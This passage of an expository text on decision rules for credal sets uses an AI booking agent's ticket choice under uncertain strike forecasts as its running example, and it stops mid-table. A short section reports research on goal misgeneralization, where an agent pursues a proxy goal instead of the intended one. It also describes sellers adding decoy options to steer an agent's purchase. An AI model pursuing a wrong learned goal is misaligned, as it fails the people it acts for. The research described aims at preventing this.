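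Ordinary independence, which expected utility satisfies, requires the order of two options to survive mixing with any third option. Gilboa and Schmeidler object that this ignores hedging. Suppose the agent can also get a voucher that is worth 100 to the user in a strike and nothing otherwise. The maximin agent prefers the train to Flexible, by 65 to 62.5. Mixing each of them half and half with the voucher gives:

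| Option | No strike | Strike | Lower expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half train, half voucher | 32.5 | 82.5 | 37.5 |
| Half Flexible, half voucher | 42.5 | 70 | 45.25 |

The order has reversed because the voucher pays when Flexible does badly, so it offsets much of Flexible's exposure to a strike. The train had no such exposure, and mixing it with the voucher creates some. Mixing in a constant option cannot reverse the order. If the agent mixes each ticket half and half with something worth 20 for certain, the lower expectations are 42.5 for the train and 41.25 for Flexible, so the train still comes first. Certainty independence therefore keeps ordinary independence only for mixtures with constant options, not for mixtures with options whose value depends on the state.

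Uncertainty aversion adds that hedging between two equally good bets with a coin toss is never worse than taking either one. For example, bets on red and on black from urn B are equally good, and a coin toss between them wins half the time whatever the urn contains. An agent that satisfies ordinary independence considers the toss exactly as good as either bet, so it satisfies this axiom too. Expected utility is therefore the special case of the theorem in which the set has only one member. But the axiom has critics. Hill points out that when the urns contain ten colours instead of two, people tend to prefer betting on the unknown urn. If that preference is reasonable, a rational agent need not be averse to uncertainty.

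The proof constructs the set from the agent's preferences. Among constant options, certainty independence is the same as ordinary independence, so von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives a utility function. Every other option is as good as some constant option, and its score is the utility of that constant option. Certainty independence then implies that adding 10 points in every state adds 10 to an option's score, and that halving its utility in every state halves its score. Uncertainty aversion implies that two options held together score at least as much as the sum of their separate scores. For example, Basic scores 50 and the voucher scores 10, but together they score 100 because they give 100 in either state. Gilboa and Schmeidler use these properties to show that, for each option, there is a distribution under which its expected utility equals its score and every other option's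 expected utility is at least that other option's score. The credal set is the smallest closed, convex set that contains these distributions, and each option's score is its lowest expected utility over the set.

Schmeidler had earlier proposed a model that replaced the probability distribution with a measure whose values need not add up as probabilities do. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) describes the 1989 theorem as keeping beliefs additive but giving up their uniqueness. Each member of the set is an ordinary probability distribution, but the agent no longer has just one. According to *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* (2025), the violations of independence that take a maximin agent far from expected utility involve large stakes, so the choice of rule matters more when an agent books a long-haul flight than when it buys a bus ticket.

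### What the theorem leaves open about beliefs

The theorem gives no independent reason to accept its axioms. Someone who thinks every rational agent must follow the sure-thing principle will regard certainty independence as too weak, and the proof contains no argument against that objection.

The theorem also does not establish that the set represents what the agent's evidence supports. *Axiomatizing Local Asymptotic Minimax Risk* (2026), which adapts the axioms to the choice of statistical estimators, notes that they guarantee only a worst case over some set of distributions, and adds another axiom to ensure that the worst case covers every possibility. In the booking example, an agent with the two forecasts could satisfy all six axioms while behaving as if the chance of a strike were between 0.2 and 0.4, or exactly 0.3.

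A set inferred from behaviour may also reflect the agent's taste for caution. Suppose two maximin agents have the same utilities but one has a larger set. Hill reports that the agent with the larger set is more averse to uncertainty, in the sense that whenever it prefers an uncertain option to a sure one, the other agent does too. If an agent bets on an unknown urn as though the chance of black lay between 0.4 and 0.6, its choices don't reveal whether it has extra information about the urn or just tolerates ignorance well. Nehring argues more generally that formal inference alone can't lead from data about behaviour to conclusions about anything beyond behaviour.

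Gilboa and Schmeidler allow the set to be interpreted as either an agent's personal priors or the possible distributions in a statistical problem, as in Wald's work. The second interpretation fits a booking agent whose designer enters a range taken from forecasts, since nobody has to infer the agent's beliefs from what it buys. But the theorem offers less support for maximin on this interpretation. Applying maximin to a narrower set would also satisfy the axioms, so they do not justify guarding against the whole range from 0.1 to 0.5.

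### A game against nature

We can understand that caution by imagining an opponent. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game Theory, Maximum Entropy, Minimum Discrepancy and Robust Bayesian Decision Theory*, describe a game between a decision maker and a player called Nature, in which one side's loss is the other's gain. In the booking example, the agent picks a ticket and Nature picks a strike chance from the credal set at the same time, so Nature cannot respond to the ticket.

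Nature wants to leave the agent with as little as possible, even if the agent makes the best reply. The best replies are:

| Strike chance | Best ticket | Its expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Basic | 90 |
| 0.2 | Basic | 80 |
| 0.3 | Flexible | 71.5 |
| 0.4 | Flexible | 67 |
| 0.444 | Flexible or train | 65 |
| 0.5 | Train | 65 |

A *least favourable distribution* is one that makes the best reply worth as little as possible. Flexible and the train are worth the same when $85 - 45q = 65$, so the chance of a strike, $q$, is 4/9, or about 0.444. Every chance from 4/9 to 0.5 is least favourable, because the agent can always get 65 from the train. The maximin agent therefore acts as if the chance of a strike were at least 4/9.

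The two players' calculations meet at 65, which is both the highest lower expectation the agent can secure and the lowest value to which Nature can hold it. In general,

$$\max_{f}\min_{p\in C}EU_p(f)=\min_{p\in C}\max_{f}EU_p(f)$$

holds for a closed, convex set and a finite number of states and options, provided the agent may choose among its options at random. The maximin choice is then also the best choice under some single distribution in the set. This gives a designer a quick way to check an answer. At a strike chance of 0.5 no ticket is worth more than 65, so no ticket, and no random choice among tickets, can have a lower expectation above 65. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Least-favourable distribution* notes that in practice people usually look for the decision that guards against the greatest loss, and do not let the distribution itself guide them.

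A designer cannot replace maximin with expected utility and a pessimistic strike chance of, say, 0.5, because the least favourable distribution depends on the decision. Suppose the agent later has to choose between the strike voucher and something worth 20 for certain. The voucher is worth $100q$, so its worst case is now the lowest strike chance, 0.1, and its lower expectation is 10. The maximin agent therefore takes the sure 20. A single-probability agent would do the same only if it put the chance of a strike at 0.2 or less, but it would buy the train ticket only if it put the chance at 0.444 or more, so no fixed probability produces both choices.

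In reality, airline staff don't care which ticket the user holds. In *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern (2011) replace Nature with a bookie in their version of the game, but they accept that most agents face nobody who is trying to make them suffer. In their account, an agent prepares for the worst because the set of probabilities is all it knows. The game is mainly useful for comparing versions of the rule. For instance, when the agent can learn something before it acts, the right choice depends on whether the bookie moves before or after the agent learns it. Maximin has trouble with plans in such cases. But if there is no opponent, the agent needs some other reason to be cautious.

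### A floor under the user's expected utility

The best reason for using maximin on a user's behalf is the guarantee it provides. If the true distribution $p^*$ is in the credal set, then for any option $f$,

$$EU_{p^*}(f)\ \ge\ \min_{p\in C}EU_p(f).$$

An option's lower expectation is therefore a lower bound on its true expected utility, and maximin picks the option with the highest lower bound. The train is worth at least 65 to the user whichever forecast is right, and no other ticket has as high a lower bound. The single-probability agent's value of 71.5 for Flexible is right only if the chance of a strike is 0.3. If the chance is 0.5, Flexible is worth 62.5.

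This matters when the user has delegated the purchase and will not see the forecasts. A user who relies on the floor has to trust only the range, while one who relies on 71.5 also has to trust the agent's decision to take the midpoint, for which it had no evidence. The argument also holds if there are no objectively true chances. Someone who agrees with de Finetti that there are none can take the floor to mean that the train is worth at least 65 under every opinion that is reasonable given the evidence.

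The guarantee applies to the average result, not to each trip. Basic has a floor of 50, but a user who holds it during a strike gets 0. The train gives the same result in both states, but maximin doesn't ensure this.

It also fails if the true probability is outside the set, as happens with Flexible when the chance of a strike is 0.8. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues warn in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) that guarding against a range around one estimate offers no protection when the estimate is far enough off. Widening the set to prevent this lowers the floors.

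### How much the caution costs

If the true chance of a strike is 0.1, Basic is worth 90, and the maximin agent gives up 25 points by buying the train ticket. The agent can also do worse than it needs to when the chance is higher. If the user makes many such journeys and the chance of a strike averages 0.3, always taking the train is worth 6.5 points less per trip than always choosing Flexible.

The agent's treatment of the forecasts is harder to defend than the size of the loss. No ticket is worth more at a strike chance of 0.5 than at a lower one, so the agent would buy the train ticket even if it had only the pessimistic forecast. It would also still buy that ticket if the optimistic forecast fell from 0.1 to 0.01. The two forecasts are equally credible, but only the pessimistic one affects the purchase. When the agent compares the voucher with a sure 20, only the optimistic one affects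 its choice.

The choice also depends heavily on the edge of the set. If the upper bound falls from 0.5 to 0.44, Flexible's lower expectation rises to 65.2 and it beats the train. A single-probability agent also switches between these tickets at 0.444, but at that threshold it rates them equally. A maximin agent whose upper bound is 0.444 may switch to the train even though Flexible would be worth 15.5 points more if the strike chance were 0.1. The switch depends on the least likely values the agent is willing to consider, about which it often has little evidence.

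In *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, Halpern and Leung (2018) raise the worry that a set draws a sharp line between possible and impossible distributions, which is similar to Williamson's worry about exact end points. Grünwald and Halpern reply that some boundaries are natural, as when an agent knows that a probability is exactly 0. This reply does not help the booking agent much, because the agent's upper bound is a forecaster's round number, and a forecaster who says 0.5 would probably not rule out 0.52.

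Very wide sets cause a more serious problem. Hill describes an agent that knows nothing about an urn of black and white balls, so its set includes every probability of drawing black from 0 to 1. Under maximin, it would rather bet on black from an urn known to hold one black ball and 99 white ones than from the unknown urn. In Halpern and Leung's example, a robot delivering 1,000 cupcakes falls downstairs and knows only that it has broken either one or ten. Continuing is worth 10,000 if one is broken and −10,000 if ten are. Checking first is worth 5,001 or −4,999, respectively, and going back for new cupcakes is worth 0. If the robot's set contains one distribution for each possibility, it goes back under maximin, however strongly other evidence suggests that only one cupcake is broken.

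A booking agent could end up doing nothing for the same reason. Suppose the train is sold out and the user scores staying at home at 45. With the original set, the agent buys Flexible, whose lower expectation is 62.5. If the agent instead allows every strike chance from 0 to 1, Flexible's lower expectation falls to 40, its score in a strike, so the agent buys nothing, even though Flexible is better than staying at home at every strike chance below 0.89. *The Objective Bayesian Programme* quotes the economist Ken Binmore's joke that only overly cautious people use minimax.

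Defenders of the rule have two main replies to the charge of excessive pessimism. Grünwald and Halpern point out that the minimax choice is often the one a single-probability agent would make with a *maximum entropy* prior, which spreads probability as evenly as the agent's information allows. Few people call that prior pessimistic. In the booking example, it gives a strike a probability of 0.5, so the agent also chooses the train. But an agent with that prior values the strike voucher at 50, while a maximin agent values it at 10, so the reply doesn't cover every decision. Grünwald and Dawid extend the match to other problems by redefining entropy to suit each one. The redefined entropy measures how badly the best available choice does, so maximising it again means finding the least favourable distribution. They also caution that minimax approaches have problems.

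The other reply is that the set should represent what the agent believes, which may be narrower than what its information allows. Hill notes that an agent with a range of 0.4 to 0.6 for the unknown urn does not prefer the urn with one black ball. This defends the rule well when the agent has a reason for its narrower range. Löhr and colleagues, for example, use sets that shrink as relevant data accumulate, and report that their method loses little average performance. Without such a reason, the designer is just changing the agent's beliefs to make it less cautious.

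### Contaminated sets

A *contaminated set*, an idea from robust statistics, makes the reduction explicit. The agent starts from one estimate, $p_0$, and allows for the possibility that something has gone wrong with it. If it gives the estimate a weight of 0.8 and leaves the other 0.2 open, its set contains every distribution of the form

$$0.8\,p_0 + 0.2\,r,$$

where $r$ can be any distribution at all. The worst $r$ for an option puts all its probability on the state in which that option does worst. The lower expectation is therefore

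$$0.8\,EU_{p_0}(f) + 0.2\,\min_s u(f(s)),$$

which is a weighted average of the option's expected utility under the estimate and its worst outcome. With an estimated strike chance of 0.3, the tickets come out as follows:

| Ticket | Expected utility at 0.3 | Worst outcome | Lower expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 70 | 0 | 56 |
| Saver | 69.5 | 17 | 59 |
| Flexible | 71.5 | 40 | 65.2 |
| Train | 65 | 65 | 65 |

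The agent now buys Flexible. The formula stays this simple however many states there are, and the central estimate counts for most of the score, so extreme possibilities can no longer determine the choice alone. A designer can also see how cautious the agent is from a single number, the weight on the worst outcome. The agent maximises expected utility if that weight is zero and considers only the worst outcome if it gets all the weight.

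With this remedy, the set covers only strike chances from 0.24 to 0.44, which leaves out both of the original forecasts. If the pessimistic forecaster is right, Flexible is worth 62.5, which is below the agent's calculated floor of 65.2. The agent therefore needs some reason to trust 0.3 more than either forecast, such as a record of comparable days. The choice is also still sensitive to the weight on the worst outcome. Flexible beats the train only while that weight is below about 0.206, so a designer who chose 0.21 instead of 0.2 would send the user by train.

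## Which other rules are there, and where do they disagree?

A designer who finds maximin too cautious can keep the agent's whole range of strike chances, from 0.1 to 0.5, and give it a different decision rule. As Löhr and colleagues point out, the main candidates all judge options by expected utility and differ in how they select distributions from the set, so for the booking agent they start from the same figures. Basic is worth 90 at a strike chance of 0.1 and 50 at 0.5, Saver 84.5 and 54.5, Flexible 80.5 and 62.5, and the train 65 at both. The agent chooses the train under maximin. With other rules and settings, it could choose any of the other three.

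### Hurwicz's rule

In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested counting the best case as well as the worst. His rule, which economists also call alpha-maxmin, scores an option by a weighted average of its lower and upper expectations:

$$a\,\min_{p\in C}EU_p(f)+(1-a)\,\max_{p\in C}EU_p(f).$$

The designer picks a number $a$ from 0 to 1. Setting it to 1 gives maximin, and setting it to 0 makes the agent consider only the best case. The tickets score $90-40a$ for Basic, $84.5-30a$ for Saver, $80.5-18a$ for Flexible and 65 for the train. The agent therefore buys Basic when $a$ is below about 0.43, Flexible from there up to about 0.86, and the train above that, but never Saver.

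For these four tickets, the rule gives the same values as a single strike probability of $0.1+0.4a$, because no ticket is worth more when a strike is more likely. The two differ on options that pay off in a strike. With $a$ at 0.7, the agent values the tickets as if the chance of a strike were 0.38, but it values the strike voucher at 22, as if the chance were 0.22.

Unlike maximin, the rule does not imply uncertainty aversion. Hill counts this in its favour if people's preferences about urns with many colours are reasonable. Suppose an agent knows nothing about an urn's contents, so the chance of drawing any colour could be anywhere from 0 to 1, and a winning bet is worth 1. A bet on any colour from that urn scores $1-a$, or 0.3 when $a$ is 0.7. The agent prefers a known urn with two equally common colours, where a bet is worth 0.5, to the unknown urn. But it prefers the unknown urn to a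 known one with ten equally common colours, where a bet is worth 0.1. The rule also avoids maximin's strange preference for an urn with one black ball in a hundred.

However, the rule can fail to tell a better option from a worse one, because it uses only the two ends of each option's interval. Bradley, in *Scientific Uncertainty and Decision Making*, considers two bets on a coin of unknown bias. One pays £1 if the next toss lands heads, and the other pays £1 only if the next ten all do. The single-toss bet is better unless the coin always or never lands heads, in which case the two are equally good. But the expected value of each bet runs from 0 to 1, so they get the same score whatever $a$ is. Maximin has the same flaw. A designer can fix this by having the agent first discard any option that another at least matches under every distribution and beats under some.

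Choosing $a$ is harder. Nothing in the forecasts supports 0.4 over 0.5, yet the choice between them determines whether the user gets Basic or Flexible. When an agent chooses for several people, its weight on the worst case may also affect how fairly it treats them. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (Blanchet, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the rule to a public planner who has enough resources to protect two of three buildings from an earthquake. If the planner protects two completely, exactly one building collapses. Spreading the resources evenly gives each building a two-thirds chance of surviving, but nobody knows how the collapses are related, so the chance of losing all three could be anything from 0 to 1/3. In the paper's model, a planner who favours equal protection must be willing to accept ambiguity or risk, and one who is averse to them protects some people at the expense of others.

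### Minimax regret

Niehans and Savage proposed judging an option by how far it falls short of the best choice available. With a credal set, the agent works out this shortfall, or *regret*, under each distribution and notes the largest:

$$\max_{p\in C}\Big(\max_{g}EU_p(g)-EU_p(f)\Big).$$

It then takes the option for which this number is smallest. The best ticket is worth 90 at a strike chance of 0.1 and 65 at 0.5, which gives these regrets:

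| Ticket | Regret at 0.1 | Regret at 0.5 | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Saver | 5.5 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Flexible | 9.5 | 2.5 | 9.5 |
| Train | 25 | 0 | 25 |

For any forecast between the two ends, regret is never larger than at the worse end, so these columns are enough. The agent buys Flexible, which is on average within 9.5 points of the best ticket, whichever forecast is right.

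Both forecasts affect this purchase, whereas the optimistic one had no effect under maximin. If that forecast fell from 0.1 to 0.01, Flexible's worst regret would rise to 14.45, and the agent would buy Saver instead. The rule also handles Bradley's coin correctly, because it compares the bets under the same distribution each time.

Another attraction of regret is that it leaves out losses that no choice could have prevented. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) rely on this in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, a proposal for training AI agents. In their main example, a mouse searches mazes for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner. An agent that does well on average may have learned to go to the corner rather than the cheese, because few of its training mazes distinguish the two goals. A second program that picks the mazes where such an agent's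 regret is largest will pick ones with the cheese somewhere else. They prove that an agent close enough to the minimax regret optimum performs almost as well as possible on any mixture of the mazes. In their experiments, training methods based on regret were more robust than training on a fixed mixture, though some of the resulting agents still pursued the wrong goal. They also found that training for the worst expected value can fail when some mazes offer little reward to any agent, because those mazes determine the worst case whatever the agent does.

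The mouse can in principle reduce its regret to zero because it can see which maze it is in, but a booking agent cannot see the true chance of a strike, and no ticket brings its worst regret below 9.5.

Regret depends only on the gaps between options, so what the user already owns also doesn't affect it. Suppose the user holds the strike voucher, which adds 100 to the value of any ticket in a strike. A maximin agent would switch from the train to Basic, which the voucher fully insures. The voucher doesn't change the gaps between the tickets, so an agent that minimises regret still buys Flexible. This is useful for an agent that seldom knows what insurance its user has.

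Halpern and Leung define regret slightly differently. They compare each option with the best one in each state and then average, so a ticket's regret includes how far it falls short of the best option in a strike, even if nobody could have predicted the strike. On their definition, the worst regrets are 32.5 for Basic, 28 for Saver, 20 for Flexible and 31.5 for the train. The choice is the same here but may differ in other cases. Comparing tickets under each distribution seems more suitable for the booking agent, which could learn the chance of a strike from better forecasts but not whether one will happen.

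### When the menu changes the choice

Now suppose that the train is not on the agent's list. It would not have bought the train ticket anyway. But the best ticket at a strike chance of 0.5 is now Flexible, at 62.5, and the regrets change:

| Ticket | Worst regret with the train | Worst regret without it |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 15 | 12.5 |
| Saver | 10.5 | 8 |
| Flexible | 9.5 | 9.5 |

Without the train, the agent buys Saver instead of Flexible. The train was the best option at 0.5, so removing it lowers the worst regrets of Basic and Saver. Flexible's worst regret does not change because it occurs at 0.1, where Basic is the best option.

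Bradley compares this to a diner who orders chicken, hears that the fish has run out, and switches to steak. The diner violates a condition that the economist Amartya Sen formulated. *Uncertainty in the Context of Pragmatist Philosophy and Rational Choice Theory* (Helzner, 2011) gives the condition as a rule that an option acceptable on a long menu must remain acceptable on any shorter menu that still includes it. The ticket choices violate the same condition, because Flexible is acceptable when there are four tickets but not when there are three.

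Sometimes a change of menu is a good reason to change one's choice, because it carries information. Bradley describes a customer who prefers salmon to tuna but orders salmon only if the chef is good. If the restaurant also serves pufferfish, which is poisonous unless prepared properly, the customer can reasonably switch from tuna to salmon, because the pufferfish suggests a skilled chef. An airline that suddenly advertises strike insurance might likewise give the agent a reason to revise its forecasts. But the agent's switch from Flexible to Saver can't be justified this way, because the agent's credal set is the same in both cases.

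Menu dependence matters most when a seller controls what the agent sees. An airline that earns more from Flexible than from Saver would benefit from including the train in the search results, even though it earns nothing from train tickets. Halpern and Leung prove that, with their definition of regret, adding options that are not strictly best in any state never changes the ranking. Likewise, a decoy such as the train can affect the booking agent's choice only if it is the best option at some strike chance between 0.1 and 0.5. A train worth 62 points would therefore have no effect. One worth 63 would raise Saver's worst regret to 8.5 without changing the purchase, and one worth more than 64 would shift the purchase to Flexible.

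Their own definition is open to the same kind of manipulation. In their example, a delivery robot does not know how many cupcakes it has broken, and checking them gives the lowest regret. They then add the option of a gamble with twice the gains and losses of carrying on with the delivery. The robot would not choose the gamble, but when it is available, carrying on without checking gives the lowest regret.

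Letting the agent choose at random does not solve the problem. Its best strategy is to buy Basic with probability 0.32 if the train is listed and 0.43 if it is not, and otherwise to buy Flexible. A designer could reduce the danger by having the agent collect options from several independent sources and exclude offers it cannot buy. But a seller willing to make a genuine offer can still influence the purchase in a way that would be impossible if the agent scored each ticket separately.

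### Rules that give a shortlist

Several theorists think it is a mistake to demand one answer from a set of probabilities, and they propose rules that exclude some options and leave the rest. Isaac Levi's rule keeps the *E-admissible* options, meaning those that maximise expected utility under at least one distribution in the set. Basic, Flexible and the train all qualify. Basic is best when the chance of a strike is up to 0.273, Flexible from there to 0.444, and the train above that. Saver does not qualify because it beats Basic only when the chance is above 0.32 and Flexible only when it is below 0.233, so it is never the best of the four.

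Helzner connects Levi's position to the pragmatist Charles Peirce's warning against blocking the path of inquiry. An agent that settles on one probability has excluded hypotheses that its evidence still allows, and Levi wanted an agent's beliefs to let it consider all of them. Unlike most theorists who accept Ellsberg's examples, Levi gave up a complete ranking of options.

Peter Walley's rule is more permissive. An option is *maximal* if no single alternative is better under every distribution in the set. Saver is maximal because Flexible and the train are both worse than Saver at a strike chance of 0.1, and Basic is worse than Saver at 0.5, so it stays on the list with the other three tickets.

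The case for keeping Saver disappears if the agent may toss a fair coin between Basic and Flexible. The toss is worth 92.5 on average if there is no strike and 20 if there is one. Saver is worth 92 and 17, so the toss is better whatever the chance of a strike. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) gives this kind of comparison as a reason to prefer E-admissibility, since no random mixture can beat an E-admissible option under every distribution. The two rules agree whenever there are only two options, or when the agent can mix its options freely. Halpern and Leung caution that some agents cannot mix options. Software can do so easily, although a user might not like the idea.

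Troffaes also gives an example in which maximin picks an option that is not E-admissible. A coin's chance of heads is between 0.28 and 0.7. One bet pays 4 on tails and nothing on heads, a second pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails, and a third option pays 2.35 either way. Maximin picks the sure 2.35, because the lowest expected payoffs of the two bets are 1.2 and 2.28. But the first bet is better than the sure payment whenever the chance of heads is below about 0.41, and the second is better whenever it is above 0.35, so no single-probability agent would take the sure payment. An agent that picks the first bet with probability 0.2 and the second otherwise has an expected payoff of 2.4, however the coin lands.

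An agent with a shortlist needs another step to choose one option, and that step can bring back the problems of other rules. Levi suggested that the agent could use considerations such as security to choose among E-admissible options. Suppose security means the highest lower expectation. In Troffaes's example, the agent first excludes the sure payment and then picks the bet that pays 3 or 2. If the bet on tails is withdrawn, the sure payment becomes E-admissible, and the agent picks it because it has the highest lower expectation. As with regret, removing a bet that the agent would not have taken changes its choice. This is one way theories like Levi's can violate Sen's condition.

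E-admissibility without a tie-breaker satisfies that condition but violates another, which requires that when options are added to a menu, those that were acceptable before either all stay acceptable or all stop being acceptable. If only Saver and Flexible are available, both are E-admissible. Adding Basic eliminates Saver but not Flexible. Bradley defends this kind of pattern by comparing it to a school team made up of the best long jumper and the best high jumper. If pupils from another class become eligible, one of them might replace the high jumper but not the long jumper. The condition makes sense only if a single scale measures every option, and those who use shortlists deny that such a scale exists.

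*Interval dominance* is the most permissive of these rules. It excludes an option only if its upper expectation is below another option's lower expectation. In the booking example, the highest lower expectation is the train's 65, and no ticket has an upper expectation below that, so the rule excludes nothing. It can also keep an option that is clearly worse than another. Suppose the airline adds a fare worth 80 without a strike and 41 with one. Flexible has a higher expectation than this fare at every chance of a strike in the range, by between 2 and 4.4 points, so the new fare is not maximal. But the new fare's interval runs from 60.5 to 76.1, which overlaps with those of the other tickets, so interval dominance keeps it.

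Interval dominance is faster to apply than maximality. Troffaes calculates that it needs two expectations per option, whereas maximality needs a separate calculation for each ordered pair of options. With 100 fares, that means 200 calculations instead of 9,900. An agent can use interval dominance as a first filter, because any option it excludes would also fail the stricter tests.

The rule can be useful by itself when options differ widely. In *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) apply it to language models. They train several small add-ons to one model, treat the resulting probabilities as a credal set, and let the model commit to an answer only if its lower probability is higher than every other answer's upper probability. Otherwise the model presents all the answers that the rule has not eliminated. On multiple-choice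 questions, the models committed to one answer in 73–91 per cent of cases and were right in 89–98 per cent of those. When the researchers corrupted the background text, the commitment rate fell from 87–92 per cent to 65–71 per cent. The rule has no threshold to tune, but the number of add-ons still matters because extra ones can only widen the intervals.

Under all three rules, narrowing the credal set can shorten the shortlist but never lengthen it. If better forecasts put the chance of a strike between 0.3 and 0.4, Flexible would be the only E-admissible ticket and the only maximal one. A long list can therefore show a user that the evidence has not settled the question. Williamson objects that an agent that cannot compare its options faces paralysis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that one reason to use sets is to represent such incomparability. This is a fair defence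 of the beliefs, but a list of four tickets is little help to a user who wanted the agent to buy one.

A small advantage can also be enough to keep an option on the shortlists. If the upper limit of the strike chance fell to 0.45, the train would beat Flexible by at most a quarter of a point, while Flexible would be 15.5 points better at the other end of the range. The train would still be both maximal and E-admissible.

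### Keeping the default

Under Bewley's rule, an agent keeps a default option unless some alternative is better under every distribution in the set. Hill observes that few people object to switching when such an alternative exists. Keeping the default in all other cases is controversial.

In the booking example, no ticket beats another across the whole range, so the agent never switches from its default. It buys the train, Basic, Saver or Flexible ticket, whichever is the default. Whoever sets the default therefore decides the purchase, and the forecasts don't affect it.

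This can be reasonable when the default reflects something the user wants, such as the ticket they usually buy. It also keeps the agent from changing its plans whenever a forecast moves slightly. But a platform could set Basic as the default because it earns a higher commission on it, and the agent would have no grounds for departing from it. Even with a neutral default, the rule may not determine which ticket to buy. If the default is to stay at home, which the user scores at 45, all four tickets beat it under every distribution. An agent that treats the first acceptable ticket as its new default will keep whichever ticket it saw first.

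As Hill describes, Gilboa and Schmeidler developed an alternative to the default with Fabio Maccheroni and Massimo Marinacci. They call a preference objectively rational if every distribution supports it, and use maximin when the distributions disagree. Under this rule the booking agent would buy the train ticket, but it could at least tell which comparisons follow from its evidence and which depend on caution.

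### The smooth ambiguity rule

The rules so far treat the distributions in the set as unweighted. In 2005 Peter Klibanoff, Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed a rule that gives them weights but does not simply average the results. If $\mu(p)$ is the weight on distribution $p$, the score of an option is

$$\sum_{p}\mu(p)\,\varphi\big(EU_p(f)\big),$$

where $\varphi$ is an increasing function. If $\varphi$ is a straight line, the rule is the same as expected utility with the averaged probability. If it flattens out as utility rises, differences between low values count for more than differences between high ones, and the agent is averse to ambiguity.

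Suppose the booking agent gives the forecasts of 0.1 and 0.5 equal weight and uses a square root for $\varphi$. Flexible's score is the average of $\sqrt{80.5}$ and $\sqrt{62.5}$, which is about 8.44. Squaring this gives about 71.2 on the original scale. The same calculation gives 68.5 for Basic, 68.7 for Saver and 65 for the train, so the agent buys Flexible. Basic scores about 1.5 points below its ordinary average of 70 because its value depends heavily on which forecast is right. Flexible scores only 0.3 below its ordinary average, and the train's score equals its average.

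The rule can produce the common choices in Ellsberg's urn, which no plain average could do. If we give equal weight to the urn having no blue balls and to its having sixty, and use the square root again, a bet on red scores about 0.58 and a bet on blue 0.41, while "blue or yellow" scores 0.82 and "red or yellow" 0.79.

Hill credits the rule with separating belief from taste, which maximin does not do. The weights represent what the agent believes, and the shape of $\varphi$ represents how much it dislikes ambiguity. Economists also find the rule convenient because most Bayesian methods still work with it. Hill objects that the theory uses a taste parameter to explain why people respond to the weight of evidence, when that response should be a matter of belief.

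A more practical difficulty for the booking agent is that the rule requires the weights that the agent had no grounds for. With the square root, the agent buys Basic if the pessimistic forecast gets a weight below 0.38, the train if the weight is above 0.85, and Flexible in between. With no aversion to ambiguity, the thresholds would be 0.43 and 0.86, so the weights matter much more here than this degree of aversion does. The designer must also fit $\varphi$ to the utility scale, because moving the scale's zero point, which is otherwise harmless, changes the effect of a square root.

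### The rules compared

In the table, an irrelevant option is one that the agent would not choose or shortlist, and the entries ignore exact ties.

| Rule | Result in the booking example | Always names one option | Ignores irrelevant options | Needs an extra parameter | Can leave the choice to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Train | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Hurwicz | Basic, Flexible or train, depending on $a$ | Yes | Yes | The weight $a$ | No |
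| Minimax regret | Flexible, or Saver if the train is not listed | Yes | No | No | No |
| E-admissibility | Basic, Flexible and train | No | Yes, unless a tie-breaker follows | No | Yes |
| Maximality | All four, or all but Saver if the agent may toss a coin | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Interval dominance | All four | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bewley's rule | Whichever ticket is the default | Not if several options beat the default | Yes, apart from the default itself | A default | Only if several options beat the default |
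| Smooth ambiguity | Flexible, with equal weights and a square root | Yes | Yes | Weights and the function $\varphi$ | No |

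## How does an agent form its set and revise it?

The decision rules start from a credal set, and some depend heavily on the set's limits. Under maximin, for example, the train beats Flexible only if the set includes strike chances above 0.444. An agent therefore needs a defensible way to choose those limits and a way to revise them when it learns something.

### Where a set comes from

Sometimes the limits follow from facts the agent already has, as they did for the chance of delays on both the outward and return journeys. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a matching result for the chance of at least one delay, which must lie between the larger of the two separate chances and their sum. If the separate chances are 0.2 and 0.3, the limits are 0.3 and 0.5. Anyone who accepts the two chances must also accept these limits.

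Pedersen and Wheeler, in *Demystifying Dilation*, describe a poll in which the interval comes from undecided voters, not from the pollster's ignorance. The pollster asks voters whether they will support Smith or Smith's only opponent. The lower probability is the share who pledge to vote for Smith, and the upper probability is the share who have not pledged to vote for the opponent. If 40 per cent back Smith and 35 per cent back the opponent, the interval runs from 0.40 to 0.65. A more careful poll would not close the gap, because the remaining 25 per cent have not made up their minds.

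The booking agent's own set comes from two forecasters who disagree. Elkin and Wheeler (2016), in *Resolving Peer Disagreements Through Imprecise Probabilities*, defend the principle that a resolution of such a disagreement should stay within the range of the views expressed. The set from 0.1 to 0.5 satisfies this principle, but so does the average. A more serious worry is that the range of opinions may be narrower than the range of reasonable ones. Two forecasters who rely on the same news reports can agree closely and both be wrong. Löhr, Mohr and colleagues (2025), in *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood*, point out a similar problem in machine learning. When researchers train several neural networks on the same data in the usual way, the networks tend to cluster around the one that fits best, so the spread of their answers understates how much is unknown.

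They propose a more systematic method, which is to include every model that explains the data nearly as well as the best one. The *likelihood* of a model $h$, written $L(h)$, is the probability it gives to the data that the agent observed. Its *relative likelihood* is its likelihood divided by that of the best-fitting model, $\hat h$. The designer picks a cut $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and the set contains the models for which

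$$\frac{L(h)}{L(\hat h)} \ge \alpha.$$

Suppose that an agent has no forecasts, only records of 20 comparable days with strikes on 6 of them. The best-fitting strike chance is 0.3. The limits of the set, and the ticket a maximin agent buys, depend on the cut:

| Cut | Strike chances in the set | Flexible's lower expectation | Ticket bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 only | 71.5 | Flexible |
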